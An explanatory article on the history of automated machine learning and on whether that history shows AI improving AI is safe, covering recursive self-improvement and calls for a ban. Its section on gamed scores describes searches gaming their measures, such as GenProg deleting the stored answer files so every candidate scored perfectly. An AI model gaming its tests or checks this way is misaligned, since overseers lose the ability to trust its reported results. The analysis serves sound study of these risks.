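# Decades of uneventful AutoML as evidence that AI improving AI is safe

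## How machine learning has been used to tune machine learning since the 1990s

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that searches for good settings, designs or training pipelines for a machine learning model, instead of a person doing it by hand. Researchers have built such software since the late 1980s with no known disaster, and some people conclude that AI improving AI is ordinary and safe, and that there is no reason to ban it. Critics answer that the older programs were narrow and their gains did not build on one another, and that AI systems that can do research themselves may not have these limits.

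### Training and the settings around it

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs the model on examples, computes how far the outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of steps, a model trained to classify photographs will classify most of them correctly.

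Before training starts, a person or a program has to choose several settings: how far each step should move the weights, how many layers the network should have, and how many times training should pass through the data. These settings are called hyperparameters, and training itself does not change them. The most familiar is the step size, or learning rate. A rate that is too high makes the weights overshoot, and the model may learn nothing, while a rate that is too low makes training take far too long. No formula gives the right value for a new problem, so practitioners find it by trial. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) called this tuning "a 'black art'" that depends on expert experience and unwritten rules of thumb.

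Testing a configuration, meaning one full set of hyperparameter values, requires training a model with it and measuring how well the model does. Tuning therefore involves two loops. The inner loop trains one model, while the outer loop chooses a configuration, receives the trained model's score and chooses the next. For much of the field's history, a researcher ran the outer loop by hand. In AutoML, a program runs it. The set of configurations the outer loop can choose from is its search space.

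The score has to come from data that the inner loop did not use, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Practitioners split their data into a training set for the inner loop, a validation set that supplies the score, and a test set that stays aside until the end. They need the test set because the winner among many candidates usually owes part of its lead to luck on the validation examples. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, write the outer-loop problem like this:

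λ̂ = argmin Ψ(λ), over λ ∈ {λ⁽¹⁾, …, λ⁽ˢ⁾}

Here λ is a configuration, Ψ(λ) is the average validation loss of the model trained with λ, and S is the number of trials. The search returns the best of the S configurations it tried, though an untried one may be better.

### An example with six models

Suppose that a person wants a network that sorts photographs into ten categories and is unsure about two hyperparameters. The learning rate could be 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, and the network could have four layers or eight. Three rates times two depths makes six configurations. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

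The program takes the first pair, a learning rate of 0.1 and four layers. It builds that network with random weights, trains it on 45,000 photographs, and records the share of 5,000 validation photographs that the network classifies correctly. It then does the same for each of the other five pairs, starting from new random weights each time.

| Learning rate | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|
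| 0.1 | 61% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 87% |
| 0.001 | 78% | 80% |

The highest score is 87%, so the program returns a learning rate of 0.01 and eight layers. The run that scored 10% did no better than guessing among ten categories, because the steps in that run were too large for the deeper network and its training failed. The person then runs the best network once on the test photographs and gets, say, 86%.

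This program had six possible answers. It could not have returned a learning rate of 0.03 or suggested collecting more photographs or using another kind of network, because none of these was in its search space. The inner loop passed only one number per model to the outer loop, which needed no information about photographs.

The procedure in the example is a grid search, which trains a model for every combination of hyperparameter values, so the number of trainings multiplies with each added hyperparameter. A third hyperparameter with four candidate values would raise the number from six to 24, and ten hyperparameters with three values each would require 59,049 trainings, which is infeasible when each takes hours. Much of the history that follows consists of attempts to find a good configuration with fewer trainings.

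### From genetic algorithms to random search

Some of the first programs to design neural networks automatically used genetic algorithms, which are modeled on biological evolution. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, each encoded as a string of symbols. It scores every candidate, makes new strings by combining pieces of two high scorers with an occasional random change, and repeats. Harp, Samad and Guha (1989) applied the method to neural networks in a prototype called NeuroGENESYS. The program set the network's broad architecture, its connections, and the parameters of its learning rule. People had chosen the learning rule, which was backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change. They had also chosen the measure of success, such as fast learning or robustness to damage. On each of several small problems, the final networks performed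 significantly better than the random ones the program had started with, though this is a much weaker test than a comparison with an expert's design.

Miller, Todd and Hegde presented *Designing Neural Networks using Genetic Algorithms* at a conference on genetic algorithms in June 1989, so the practice is slightly older than the 1990s. Ten years later, Xin Yao's survey *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (1999) divided the field by what evolution acted on: a network's weights, its architecture, or its learning rule. Researchers were therefore discussing programs that search for better learning procedures, as well as better models, well before deep learning.

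Conventional learning algorithms also had parameters to tune. In 1995 Ron Kohavi and George John described a search program, called a wrapper, that treated the learning algorithm as a black box. It ran the algorithm repeatedly with different parameter settings, estimated the error of each on held-out data, and kept the settings with the lowest estimate. This is the six-model example with a better way of choosing the next configuration. People supplied the learning algorithm and the list of parameters the search could change.

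None of this replaced tuning by hand. As late as 2011, *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* described the task as traditionally "the job of humans", because people are very efficient when only a few trials are possible. By then, clusters of computers and graphics processors (GPUs) had made many more trials possible. Bergstra and Bengio wrote that researchers also stuck with manual tuning and grids, despite decades of work on optimisation, because tuning by hand teaches them something about how the model responds and needs no extra software, and because a grid is easy to program and to spread over many machines.

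Their own proposal was about as simple. They kept the same search space and drew each configuration at random. They compared this with a 2007 study that had tuned small neural networks by grid search, using about 100 trials per data set on average, and repeated its task on the same eight sets of images. The program chose values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate (from 0.001 to 10) and the number of hidden units (from 18 to 1,024). People had fixed those ranges, the network's single-hidden-layer form and the training method. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat the grid searches of about 100.

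This is because a grid can waste training runs on repeated values. In the six-model example above, six runs test only three learning rates, each twice. If depth hardly matters for the problem, half the runs are repetition, whereas six random draws would test six different rates. Bergstra and Bengio estimated that only one to four of the seven hyperparameters had much effect on any one data set. The learning rate always did, but which others mattered varied between data sets, so nobody could have designed the right grid in advance.

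They also calculated how quickly random search succeeds. If 1% of the search space contains good configurations, the chance that T random draws hit at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ᵀ, which is 63% after 100 draws and 95% after 300. This chance depends on the share of good configurations rather than the number of hyperparameters, but that share can shrink when people widen the space. When the two researchers added several ways of preprocessing the images, bringing the total to nine hyperparameters, random search needed 32 trials instead of eight to beat grid search consistently, because many of the new options hurt performance. With 64 trials or more, it found better models than it had in the narrower space.

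### Choosing the next trial from a model of the earlier ones

Unlike random search, Bayesian optimisation uses the scores of the configurations already tried to choose the next one. The method dates from the 1970s, and Snoek and colleagues worked out how to make it practical for tuning learning algorithms.

Bayesian optimization relies on a surrogate model, a statistical model that stands in for training and takes much less computation. The surrogate uses the configurations tried so far and their validation errors to predict the error μ(x) of any untried configuration x and to estimate the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction. Snoek and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar errors. The uncertainty σ is small near configurations already tried and large far from all of them.

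The program then needs a rule for turning the two numbers into a choice. Under the expected-improvement rule it asks of each candidate by how much, on average, a trial would beat the best error so far, counting a trial that fails to beat it as zero. For a Gaussian process the answer has a closed form:

EI(x) = σ(x) · [γ Φ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (best error so far − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution. As an invented example, suppose the best error so far is 18%. Candidate A is close to the current best, and the surrogate predicts an error of 17.5% with an uncertainty of 0.5 points. Candidate B is in a region the program hasn't tried, and the surrogate predicts an error of 19% with an uncertainty of 3 points. For A, γ is 1 and the expected improvement is 0.54 points. For B, γ is −1/3 and the expected improvement is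 0.76 points. The program trains B, even though its predicted error is worse than the best so far, because B could turn out to be much better. A rule based only on the probability of some improvement would choose A, at 84% against 37%, and would tend to stay near candidates already tried. After training B, the program adds the new score, refits the surrogate and chooses again.

The best-known result in the 2012 paper is on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Alex Krizhevsky had built a three-layer network for it and carefully tuned it by hand to a test error of 18%, which equalled the best published result at the time without artificially enlarging the training data. Snoek and colleagues kept his network and code and let the program choose nine hyperparameters: the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, four penalties on the size of the weights,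 and three settings of a normalisation step. The program's best configuration had a test error of 14.98%. Some of its settings were far from Krizhevsky's, including a learning rate about a hundred times smaller.

Another experiment in the paper used a model that sorts documents by topic. Earlier researchers had tuned the model by trying a grid of 288 configurations. Each training run took five to ten hours, so the full grid took 60 to 120 processor-days. When Bayesian optimisation was allowed to choose values between the grid points, it found better settings in a fraction of the runs.

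The surrogate has its own settings, such as how smoothly it assumes the error varies between configurations. That choice made a significant difference to the result on a task of finding patterns in protein sequences. Snoek and colleagues handled the surrogate's parameters automatically by averaging over many plausible values, but they chose the general form of the smoothness assumption themselves.

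Five years later, Google was running the technique as an internal service. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) reported that the service had become "the de facto parameter tuning engine at Google". A user listed the hyperparameters, gave each one a range or a set of allowed values, and named the number to maximise or minimise. The user's own program then repeatedly requested a suggestion from the service, trained a model with it, and reported the score. For jobs of fewer than a thousand trials, the default method was a Gaussian process with expected improvement, as described above. For jobs with tens of thousands of trials or more, Google's engineers recommended a simpler local search, because the computation needed for a basic Gaussian process implementation grows with the cube of the number of trials.

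Vizier could also stop a training run early if its first scores looked poor. On deep neural networks, this gave results of about the same quality for roughly half the processor time. It could also use data from earlier tuning jobs as a starting point for later ones. In a test of 30 successive jobs, each tuning ten hyperparameters in only six trials, the average distance from the best possible score ended at 37% of what random search achieved. Later jobs therefore benefited from earlier ones, but Vizier still used the earlier data according to a rule that engineers had written.

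One research project on recurrent neural networks ran tuning jobs totalling millions of trials, each a separate trained model, though Golovin and colleagues call it an extreme example. Song reports in *Open Source Vizier*, a set of slides from the Vizier team, that the service has thousands of monthly users and has tuned millions of objectives, with Search, Ads and YouTube among its customers. Golovin and colleagues credit it with notable improvements to the models behind many Google products but give no overall figure. They also used it to choose font sizes and colours for web pages and to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. For the cookies, Vizier proposed amounts of butter and cayenne, contractors baked each batch, and staff in the company's cafes filled in a survey that provided the score.

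### Searching for the network itself

Vizier and the Bayesian methods before it mostly adjusted values inside a design that people had supplied. Neural architecture search is AutoML that searches for the structure of a neural network. The genetic programs of 1989 already did this on a small scale. Its modern form and its fame date from *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), written at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups.

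Their outer loop was itself a small neural network, which they called the controller. It specified an image-recognition network one choice at a time. For each layer, it picked the height and width of the filters (the small windows that slide across the image), each from 1, 3, 5 and 7. It also picked the number of filters from four options and which earlier layers should feed into this one. Filter size and number alone give 64 possibilities per layer, so a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵ versions, about 10²⁷, before counting the connections.

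The controller improved by reinforcement learning, which means learning from a reward instead of from correct answers. The procedure went round as follows:

1. The controller sampled a description, choosing each item according to its current probabilities.
2. The system built that network, trained it for 50 passes through the data, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 validation images.
3. It compared the reward R, computed from that accuracy, with a running average b of earlier results.
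4. It changed the controller's weights in proportion to (R − b) times the gradient of the log-probability of the choices made. If the network had beaten the average, every choice in its description became more likely. If it had fallen short, they became less likely.

The controller did not choose everything. Zoph and Le fixed the kinds of layer, the available filter sizes, the data, the training recipe for every candidate (taken from an earlier paper by other researchers), and the schedule on which candidate networks grew deeper. The search also took a very large amount of computation for the time. The system trained 12,800 architectures in all, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the duration as two weeks, which amounts to about 11,200 GPU-days, or about thirty years on a single GPU.

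Four years earlier, Bayesian optimisation had brought the test error on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, down to 14.98%. Hand-designed networks had since reached 3.74%, and a newer variant 3.46%. The controller's first design had 15 layers and an error of 5.50%. Its best had 39 layers and an error of 4.47%, with the researchers choosing in advance the two depths at which the network would shrink the image. They then widened that design by adding 40 filters to every layer, which increased it from 7.1 million weights to 37.4 million and lowered the error to 3.65%. This last figure appears in the paper's abstract, described as 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best model of a similar type. The program found a competitive structure, but that structure beat the 3.74% network only after people had enlarged it, and it did not beat the 3.46% one.

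The controller did better in the second experiment, where it designed a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that reads text word by word. It evaluated some 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. On Penn Treebank, a standard body of English text, the new cell achieved a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The controller also beat a random search of the same space, a comparison to which later researchers gave much more weight. Using the cell in Google's translation system without further tuning raised the system's score by 0.5 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality, a gain that Zoph and Le call "not huge".

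The controller in this experiment was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent design of the period. It found a cell that was better than an LSTM at modelling language. In principle, the researchers could have rebuilt the controller with the new cell and run the search again to see whether it found something even better, but they report no such experiment. They released the cell for other people to use and kept the controller's original architecture.

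AutoML lacks that step, so it differs from recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to an AI system makes that system or its successor better at producing further improvements. An AutoML controller does improve within a single run, because it learns from the scores of its earlier proposals. But the design it produces does not change the system that produced it.

### Language models in the outer loop

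Since 2025, large language models have increasingly replaced the random draws, surrogates and controllers that proposed candidates in earlier systems. A general model reads a program together with the results of earlier attempts and writes a changed version. Ordinary software runs and scores the new version, and the model proposes again. The outer loop is the same, but the search space is now whatever the model can write as text.

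The first examples are somewhat older than the trend. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots and the software agents that preceded them, mentions STOP, a 2024 system that applies a code-improving program to its own source code. In the later Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify themselves. Both systems run tests to decide which versions are better. Other systems change parts of the training process that earlier AutoML usually took as given. Eureka uses the results of simulated training to rewrite the code that defines a robot's reward. In ENPIRE, a 2026 system, coding agents change the training infrastructure based on experiments on real robots. The review lists prompts, code, rewards and workflows among the things that such software agents can alter, and it places AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing system, in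 the same family.

When a language model searches for improvements by writing code, people still choose the starting program, the tests and the budget. Each trial uses the language model as well as computing time. Earlier methods could pick a configuration that did well on the validation set by luck, and the problem is greater with generated code because a candidate program may overfit its evaluator. A grid search can exploit a flaw in the score only if one of its listed configurations happens to do so, while a system that writes code has many more ways to exploit it.

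Some language models do more than propose candidates in a loop that people designed. A research-capable model is a general model that can carry out substantial parts of AI research, such as forming hypotheses, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, explains why such models might behave differently from a tuning service. If AI systems speed up AI research, the research yields systems that are faster, more capable or cheap enough to run in greater numbers, and those systems may speed up research again. The effect would probably be largest if AI could do all of the research, but the report also includes partial cases, such as models that select or create training data for their successors. It says that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that the point at which bottlenecks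 would slow this feedback loop is unknown.

Whether any existing system counts as recursively self-improving depends on how strictly the term is defined. Luo and colleagues, who define it strictly, point out that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without recursion. Under their definition, improvement is recursive only if what the system retains from earlier improvements makes its next revision better, and the component that does the revising uses what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. None of the robot studies they reviewed had isolated a gain that came from recursion. Vizier and the 2016 controller do not meet this definition, because people wrote the procedure that did the improving and it did not change.

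*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on how AI speeds up its own development, uses the term "recursive improvement" much more broadly. It places AutoML platforms at one end of a spectrum of research automation and argues that AI already improves recursively, because thousands of tools each save researchers a little work and researchers use the time to build better tools. On this view, people remain part of the loop, and the history of AutoML is the early history of recursive improvement. The essay draws no conclusion about safety from that history. Drawing one requires either this broad sense of the term or a separate reason to think that a tuning program and a model that can do research carry similar risks.

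## The argument from the track record, premise by premise

Written out in full, the track-record argument, which runs from AutoML's uneventful history to the safety of AI improving AI, has five steps:

1. Machine learning programs have improved other machine learning programs since the 1990s.
2. This has caused no serious incident.
3. Research-capable models that improve AI are more of the same.
4. So they will probably be safe too.
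5. So a ban on AI self-improvement is unwarranted.

The five steps are a reconstruction from claims that different people have made, and some of them would reject the conclusion. No named opponent of a ban appears to have published all five steps together.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the past. Step 3 compares the old programs with the new ones, and step 4 is a prediction based on that comparison. Step 5 needs a further premise, because whether to ban something that is "probably safe" also depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose that research-capable models had a 95% chance of causing no serious harm (an invented figure). The remaining 5% might well be a reason to ban them if a failure could kill a great many people, though the same chance of a spoiled dinner would be no reason to ban a kitchen appliance. Anyone who moves from step 4 to step 5 is therefore also assuming that the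 expected harm from the models is smaller than the loss from a ban.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is loose, which also affects step 5. AI companies disagree about what it means, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times carried in September 2026. Some count any feedback from AI on the improvement of a model, while others count only fully autonomous improvement. A ban using the broad definition would cover every tuning program in use, but one using the narrow definition would not cover AutoML.

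The best-known recent proposal uses the narrow sense. Yoshua Bengio, who received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. He is concerned about AI systems that develop more capable successors without meaningful human oversight. Only step 3 of the argument connects the history of AutoML to such systems.

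### Three versions of the argument

How much work step 3 has to do depends on how much a person wants the record to prove.

The weakest version of the argument uses AutoML as a counterexample to the claim that every case of AI improving AI is dangerous. Zoph and Le's 2016 controller was a neural network that designed other neural networks, and it was not dangerous, so the claim is false. The argument is deductive, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true too, whatever research-capable models do later. It doesn't need step 3, and it needs steps 1 and 2 to hold for only one case, so it would still work if another AutoML system turned out to have caused an accident.

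A lack of harm so far does not prove that something is safe, since a drunk driver can get home uninjured. The better reason to call the controller harmless is that it could only choose filter sizes, connections and similar items from menus that people had written. That reason is based on how the program worked, so it would have been just as good on the program's first day as after thirty years.

This version concludes only that some AI improving AI is not dangerous. A person can accept that and still think that research-capable models are extremely dangerous. The conclusion counts against a ban only if the ban's wording or justification is broad enough to cover AutoML, and Bengio's proposal is not that broad.

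The middle version treats the record as one piece of evidence about the next case. In symbols, it amounts to

P(safe | record) > P(safe)

where P(safe) is the probability that research-capable models will improve AI without serious harm, as someone would judge it before learning about AutoML's history, and P(safe | record) is the same person's probability afterwards. This version needs steps 1 and 2 for the record as a whole. It also needs a mild form of step 3, in which research-capable models resemble AutoML in at least some of the respects that affect safety. The inequality gives no size for the change. A person whose estimate of the risk fell from 30% to 29% and one whose estimate fell from 30% to 3% would both be accepting the middle version (again, the figures are invented), though only the second has much reason to change their mind about a ban.

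The size depends in part on the choice of reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new case. AutoML is one candidate, and compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, are another. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang puts AI in the reference class of compilers, according to *Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, an entry in a list of common questions about AI safety. A compiler that produces faster programs can compile itself to run faster, but the gains soon stop. Chiang's comparison concerns how far self-improvement can go, and would support step 4 only if the danger came from improvement that does not stop. The same entry lists François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued in 2017 that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice.

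The strongest version of the argument says the record settles the matter by proving that AI improving AI is safe. This requires every step to hold in full. Step 2 must have no exceptions, and step 3 must mean that research-capable models and their successors differ from AutoML in no respect that affects safety. The successors matter because the worry about self-improvement is mainly about what happens several rounds later. The strongest version also depends on the unstated premise about the size of the possible harm. One relevant difference between a tuning program and an AI researcher would make this version fail, whereas it would only weaken the evidence in the middle version.

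| Version | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | True of one case | Not needed | Not all AI improving AI is dangerous |
| Middle | True of the record as a whole | Alike in some respects that affect safety | Research-capable models are less likely to cause serious harm than one would think without the record |
| Strongest | True without exception | Alike in every respect that affects safety | Research-capable models are safe, and a ban is unwarranted |

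### Who has said that AI already improves AI

Step 1 has the most support in print, and much of it comes from people who worry about AI. Thomas Woodside's 2022 post, *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, begins, "Recursive self-improvement is already here." He credited the point to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, to the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and to Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning. His seven examples, dated from 2016 to 2022, were neural architecture search, AlphaGo (the Go program that improved by playing against itself), AI control of data-centre cooling, the code-suggestion tool GitHub Copilot, and three uses of machine learning to improve chips or compilers.

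Woodside did not conclude that any of this was safe. He pointed out that all of his examples rely on people, and thought that their slowness was currently preventing a sudden runaway, but he expected people to become less and less involved. To readers who found the list underwhelming, he replied that "the start of an exponential often feels underwhelming". He said its purpose was mostly forecasting, with some outreach to people who already cared about AI risk. Commenters disagreed about whether the examples were evidence against a sudden takeoff. One suggested calling the existing kind of self-improvement "subcritical", because a unit of resources put into it does not yet quickly return more than a unit. If there is such a threshold, we would expect a long quiet period below it, and step 3 fails when a system crosses it.

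Woodside published a follow-up, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, in December 2022 and then kept a longer list for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. By October 2023 that list, *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), had 39 entries, including a paper on using GPT-4 for neural architecture search. The list's introduction mentions warnings that such self-improvement, if scaled up, "could lead to AI spiraling beyond human control". Woodside, the most thorough collector of evidence for step 1, therefore presented it alongside a warning that contradicts step 4.

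In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues name neural architecture search and automated hyperparameter tuning as examples of weak, non-autonomous improvement loops that are "arguably already at play". They do not infer that fully autonomous self-improvement would be safe, or even that it would work. They write that it might fizzle out for lack of good feedback or that its need for resources might explode, and they call its dynamics "poorly understood".

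They also divide recursive improvement into three mechanisms. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors. They can produce data, such as proofs, papers and software tools, that later systems learn from or reuse. Groups of AI systems can also specialise, then use the resources this saves to grow and specialise further. AutoML belongs almost entirely to the first mechanism, so even a perfect safety record for AutoML would be weak evidence about the safety of the other two.

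John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the point about language models in the Associated Press story. He said that people who fear self-improvement largely fear a runaway superintelligence, but that in a more grounded sense, a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. People use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Researchers have also tried to get models to train and improve new AI systems, with minor improvements but no big creative leaps. This is the closest Thickstun comes to step 3, and it is about the size of the gains, not the safety of the process. In the same story Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replied that companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps and called the attempt "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

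Step 1 can be stretched further to include ordinary training, in which a model finds its own weights. *Self-Improving AI* (2025) describes this as the first practical form of AI that improves itself, which it says has been the field's primary goal since its inception. On that reading, the record covers nearly every model ever trained. But according to the paper, architecture, data, objective and code used to stay mostly fixed while the weights improved, and current work extends the search to all of them, with models that create their own training data and judge their own performance. Counting ordinary training therefore makes the record much longer, but it also makes the typical case in it less like a research-capable model.

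### Who has said that the new systems are more of the same

Of the three people Woodside credited, Drexler has the view closest to step 3. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, his later essay on AI research tools, he describes "a gradual accumulation of capabilities, not sudden systemic leaps", running from AutoML to the automation of research. He also says that the small improvements compound. His example is hyperparameter tuning, where better search methods are often at least ten times as efficient as a simple grid. His account supports the continuity that step 3 requires, but it contradicts the common reply that AutoML was harmless because its gains did not build on one another. Drexler also thinks that continuous progress could bring major change. He writes that removing one bottleneck in research brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them "would mean a revolution".

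Clark now rejects step 3. In May 2026 he told the news site Axios that the ideas for improving a technology have always had to come from people outside it (relayed in PJ Media, 2026). He called a technology that can generate ideas for its own improvement "a new concept". He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to make a better version of itself on request, completely autonomously.

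LeCun opposes the calls to slow down, but on different grounds. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he rejected the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he considers large language models very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. If he is right, such models may never do research well enough for step 3 to matter. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also argues from limits. He grants that models have become much better at tasks with automatically checkable answers, including coding, but denies that this shows progress in the other abilities that exponential self-improvement would require. Because such arguments depend on the models' limits, evidence of a more capable model would undercut them, though it would not change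 the history of AutoML.

Other opponents of restrictions do not use the record either. Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher quoted by Willison (2026), wants to open up recursive self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible" because he fears the imbalance of power that results when only the leading company can use its best model for research. In the social media reactions that BOL News collected, critics of Bengio's proposal mainly objected that governments could not enforce a ban and that controls could limit innovation.

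The closest thing to the whole argument is *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI and was giving his own views. Ball describes using AI to improve AI as "a longstanding practice in the field" and objects to policies that treat it as pathological. He distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for new track. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even humans do not do this, since parents do not design better brains for their children.

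Ball opposes a ban on weak recursion, even though he thinks it could make AI progress faster than ever over the next year or so and significantly raise the risks in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine. He would allow it because the same abilities would bring large benefits, and because AI companies rely on AI for safety work, such as monitoring other AI systems for misbehaviour. He would still require the largest companies to accept outside evaluators and audits. For strong recursion, which he calls "a genuinely new thing under the sun", he wants laws and norms worldwide that keep people in practical control. He therefore reaches step 5 for weak recursion by weighing risks against benefits, without steps 2 and 4, and rejects step 3 for strong recursion.

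It is less clear where Ball would put a system between weak and strong recursion, such as a model that chooses its own experiments but works towards goals set by managers. AI companies are likely to build many such models before they build one that needs no managers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Ball accepted this as good evidence of weak recursion but saw almost no evidence of the strong kind, because he suspected that people were still specifying most of the tasks. In February, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he had written that nobody knew whether automated research would only speed up familiar progress or lead to "something altogether new".

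## Whether the record is free of incidents

Step 2 of the track-record argument holds that decades of AutoML have caused no serious incident. Whether that is true depends on what counts as one. A catastrophe is an event that kills many people or does lasting damage to a society. A real-world harm is any injury, loss or damage outside the experiment, however small. A gamed score is a high score that a search reached in a way its designers did not want, whether or not anyone suffered. (A configuration that wins on the validation set by luck does not count as gaming.)

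Nobody has documented a catastrophe caused by AutoML, and one would be hard to miss. The claim that AutoML has caused no real-world harm is weaker, because small harms are easy to overlook and researchers have found a few possible cases. The record does include cases of gamed scores.

### Searches that gamed their scores

The main early collection of such cases is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who use genetic algorithms and similar methods to breed programs, robots and simulated creatures. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 people. Because they picked a "greatest hits", the collection can't show how often searches go wrong. But Lehman and colleagues think these methods probably surprise their users most often by selecting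 for something other than what the experimenter intended.

Several of the searches designed neural networks, which makes them AutoML. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures together with the small networks that controlled them. He scored each creature on its average speed during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movement. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over, so Sims had to let each creature settle before he began scoring.

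A later experiment, by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, is closer to modern AutoML because its goal was to evolve networks that could learn. Each network met a series of objects and had to learn from reward and punishment which were food and which were poison. The researchers changed the edible objects at random every generation so that networks could not evolve with the answer built in. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get the right answer by reversing its last reward signal. They solved the problem by randomising the order.

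In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe competition on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so the search had succeeded by breaking other people's software, though the stakes were trivial.

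GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. It repairs ordinary software, so it isn't AutoML, but it shows what can happen when a search can edit code. When researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. In another experiment, the score compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks. In a third project, researchers capped processor time, and GenProg wrote programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none.

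### Harm outside the experiment

None of these cases hurt anyone. The best evidence of real-world harm concerns the security of automatically designed networks and the energy that searches use.

Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared networks from ten methods of neural architecture search with seven well-known networks designed by people. They trained them all the same way on three collections of small photographs. The searched networks were often slightly more accurate, but they also tended to be easier to attack. One attack makes a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Pang and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images. More than 300 of the altered images fooled seven of the searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones. In another attack, which corrupts the training data, they gave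 random labels to a fifth of the training images in a 100-category collection, and the searched networks lost 4 percentage points more accuracy than the others. It was also easier to copy a searched network by querying it, and to work out whether a particular image had been in its training data.

Pang and colleagues trace this to how the search selects candidates. Training every candidate to the end would take too long, so most methods judge candidates early and favour those that learn fast. These networks tend to have a smooth loss, meaning that it changes steadily and predictably as the weights change. This makes them easier to train, but they also respond predictably to changes in their input, which helps an attacker find the most damaging change to an image. The researchers could reduce the weakness by steering the search towards deeper structures with fewer shortcuts between layers,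 with some loss of accuracy and some increase in search time.

The experiments all took place in a laboratory, and the paper reports no attacks on searched networks in use. The result therefore shows a hazard rather than actual harm, but it does show that a search can make a model worse in a way its score doesn't measure.

The energy use is a real cost, though people have disagreed about its size by a factor of 88. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions of a Google search that had produced the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the network design behind today's language models. The search paper gave the total number of training steps. From that, Strubell and colleagues worked out that a machine with eight GPUs would have needed 274,120 hours. They multiplied this by the machine's power draw, by the average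 overhead of a data centre and by the average emissions of American electricity:

274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 × 0.954 lb per kWh ≈ 626,000 lb of CO₂ equivalent

That is 284 metric tons, or about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, including fuel. The search raised the best translation score by 0.1 BLEU.

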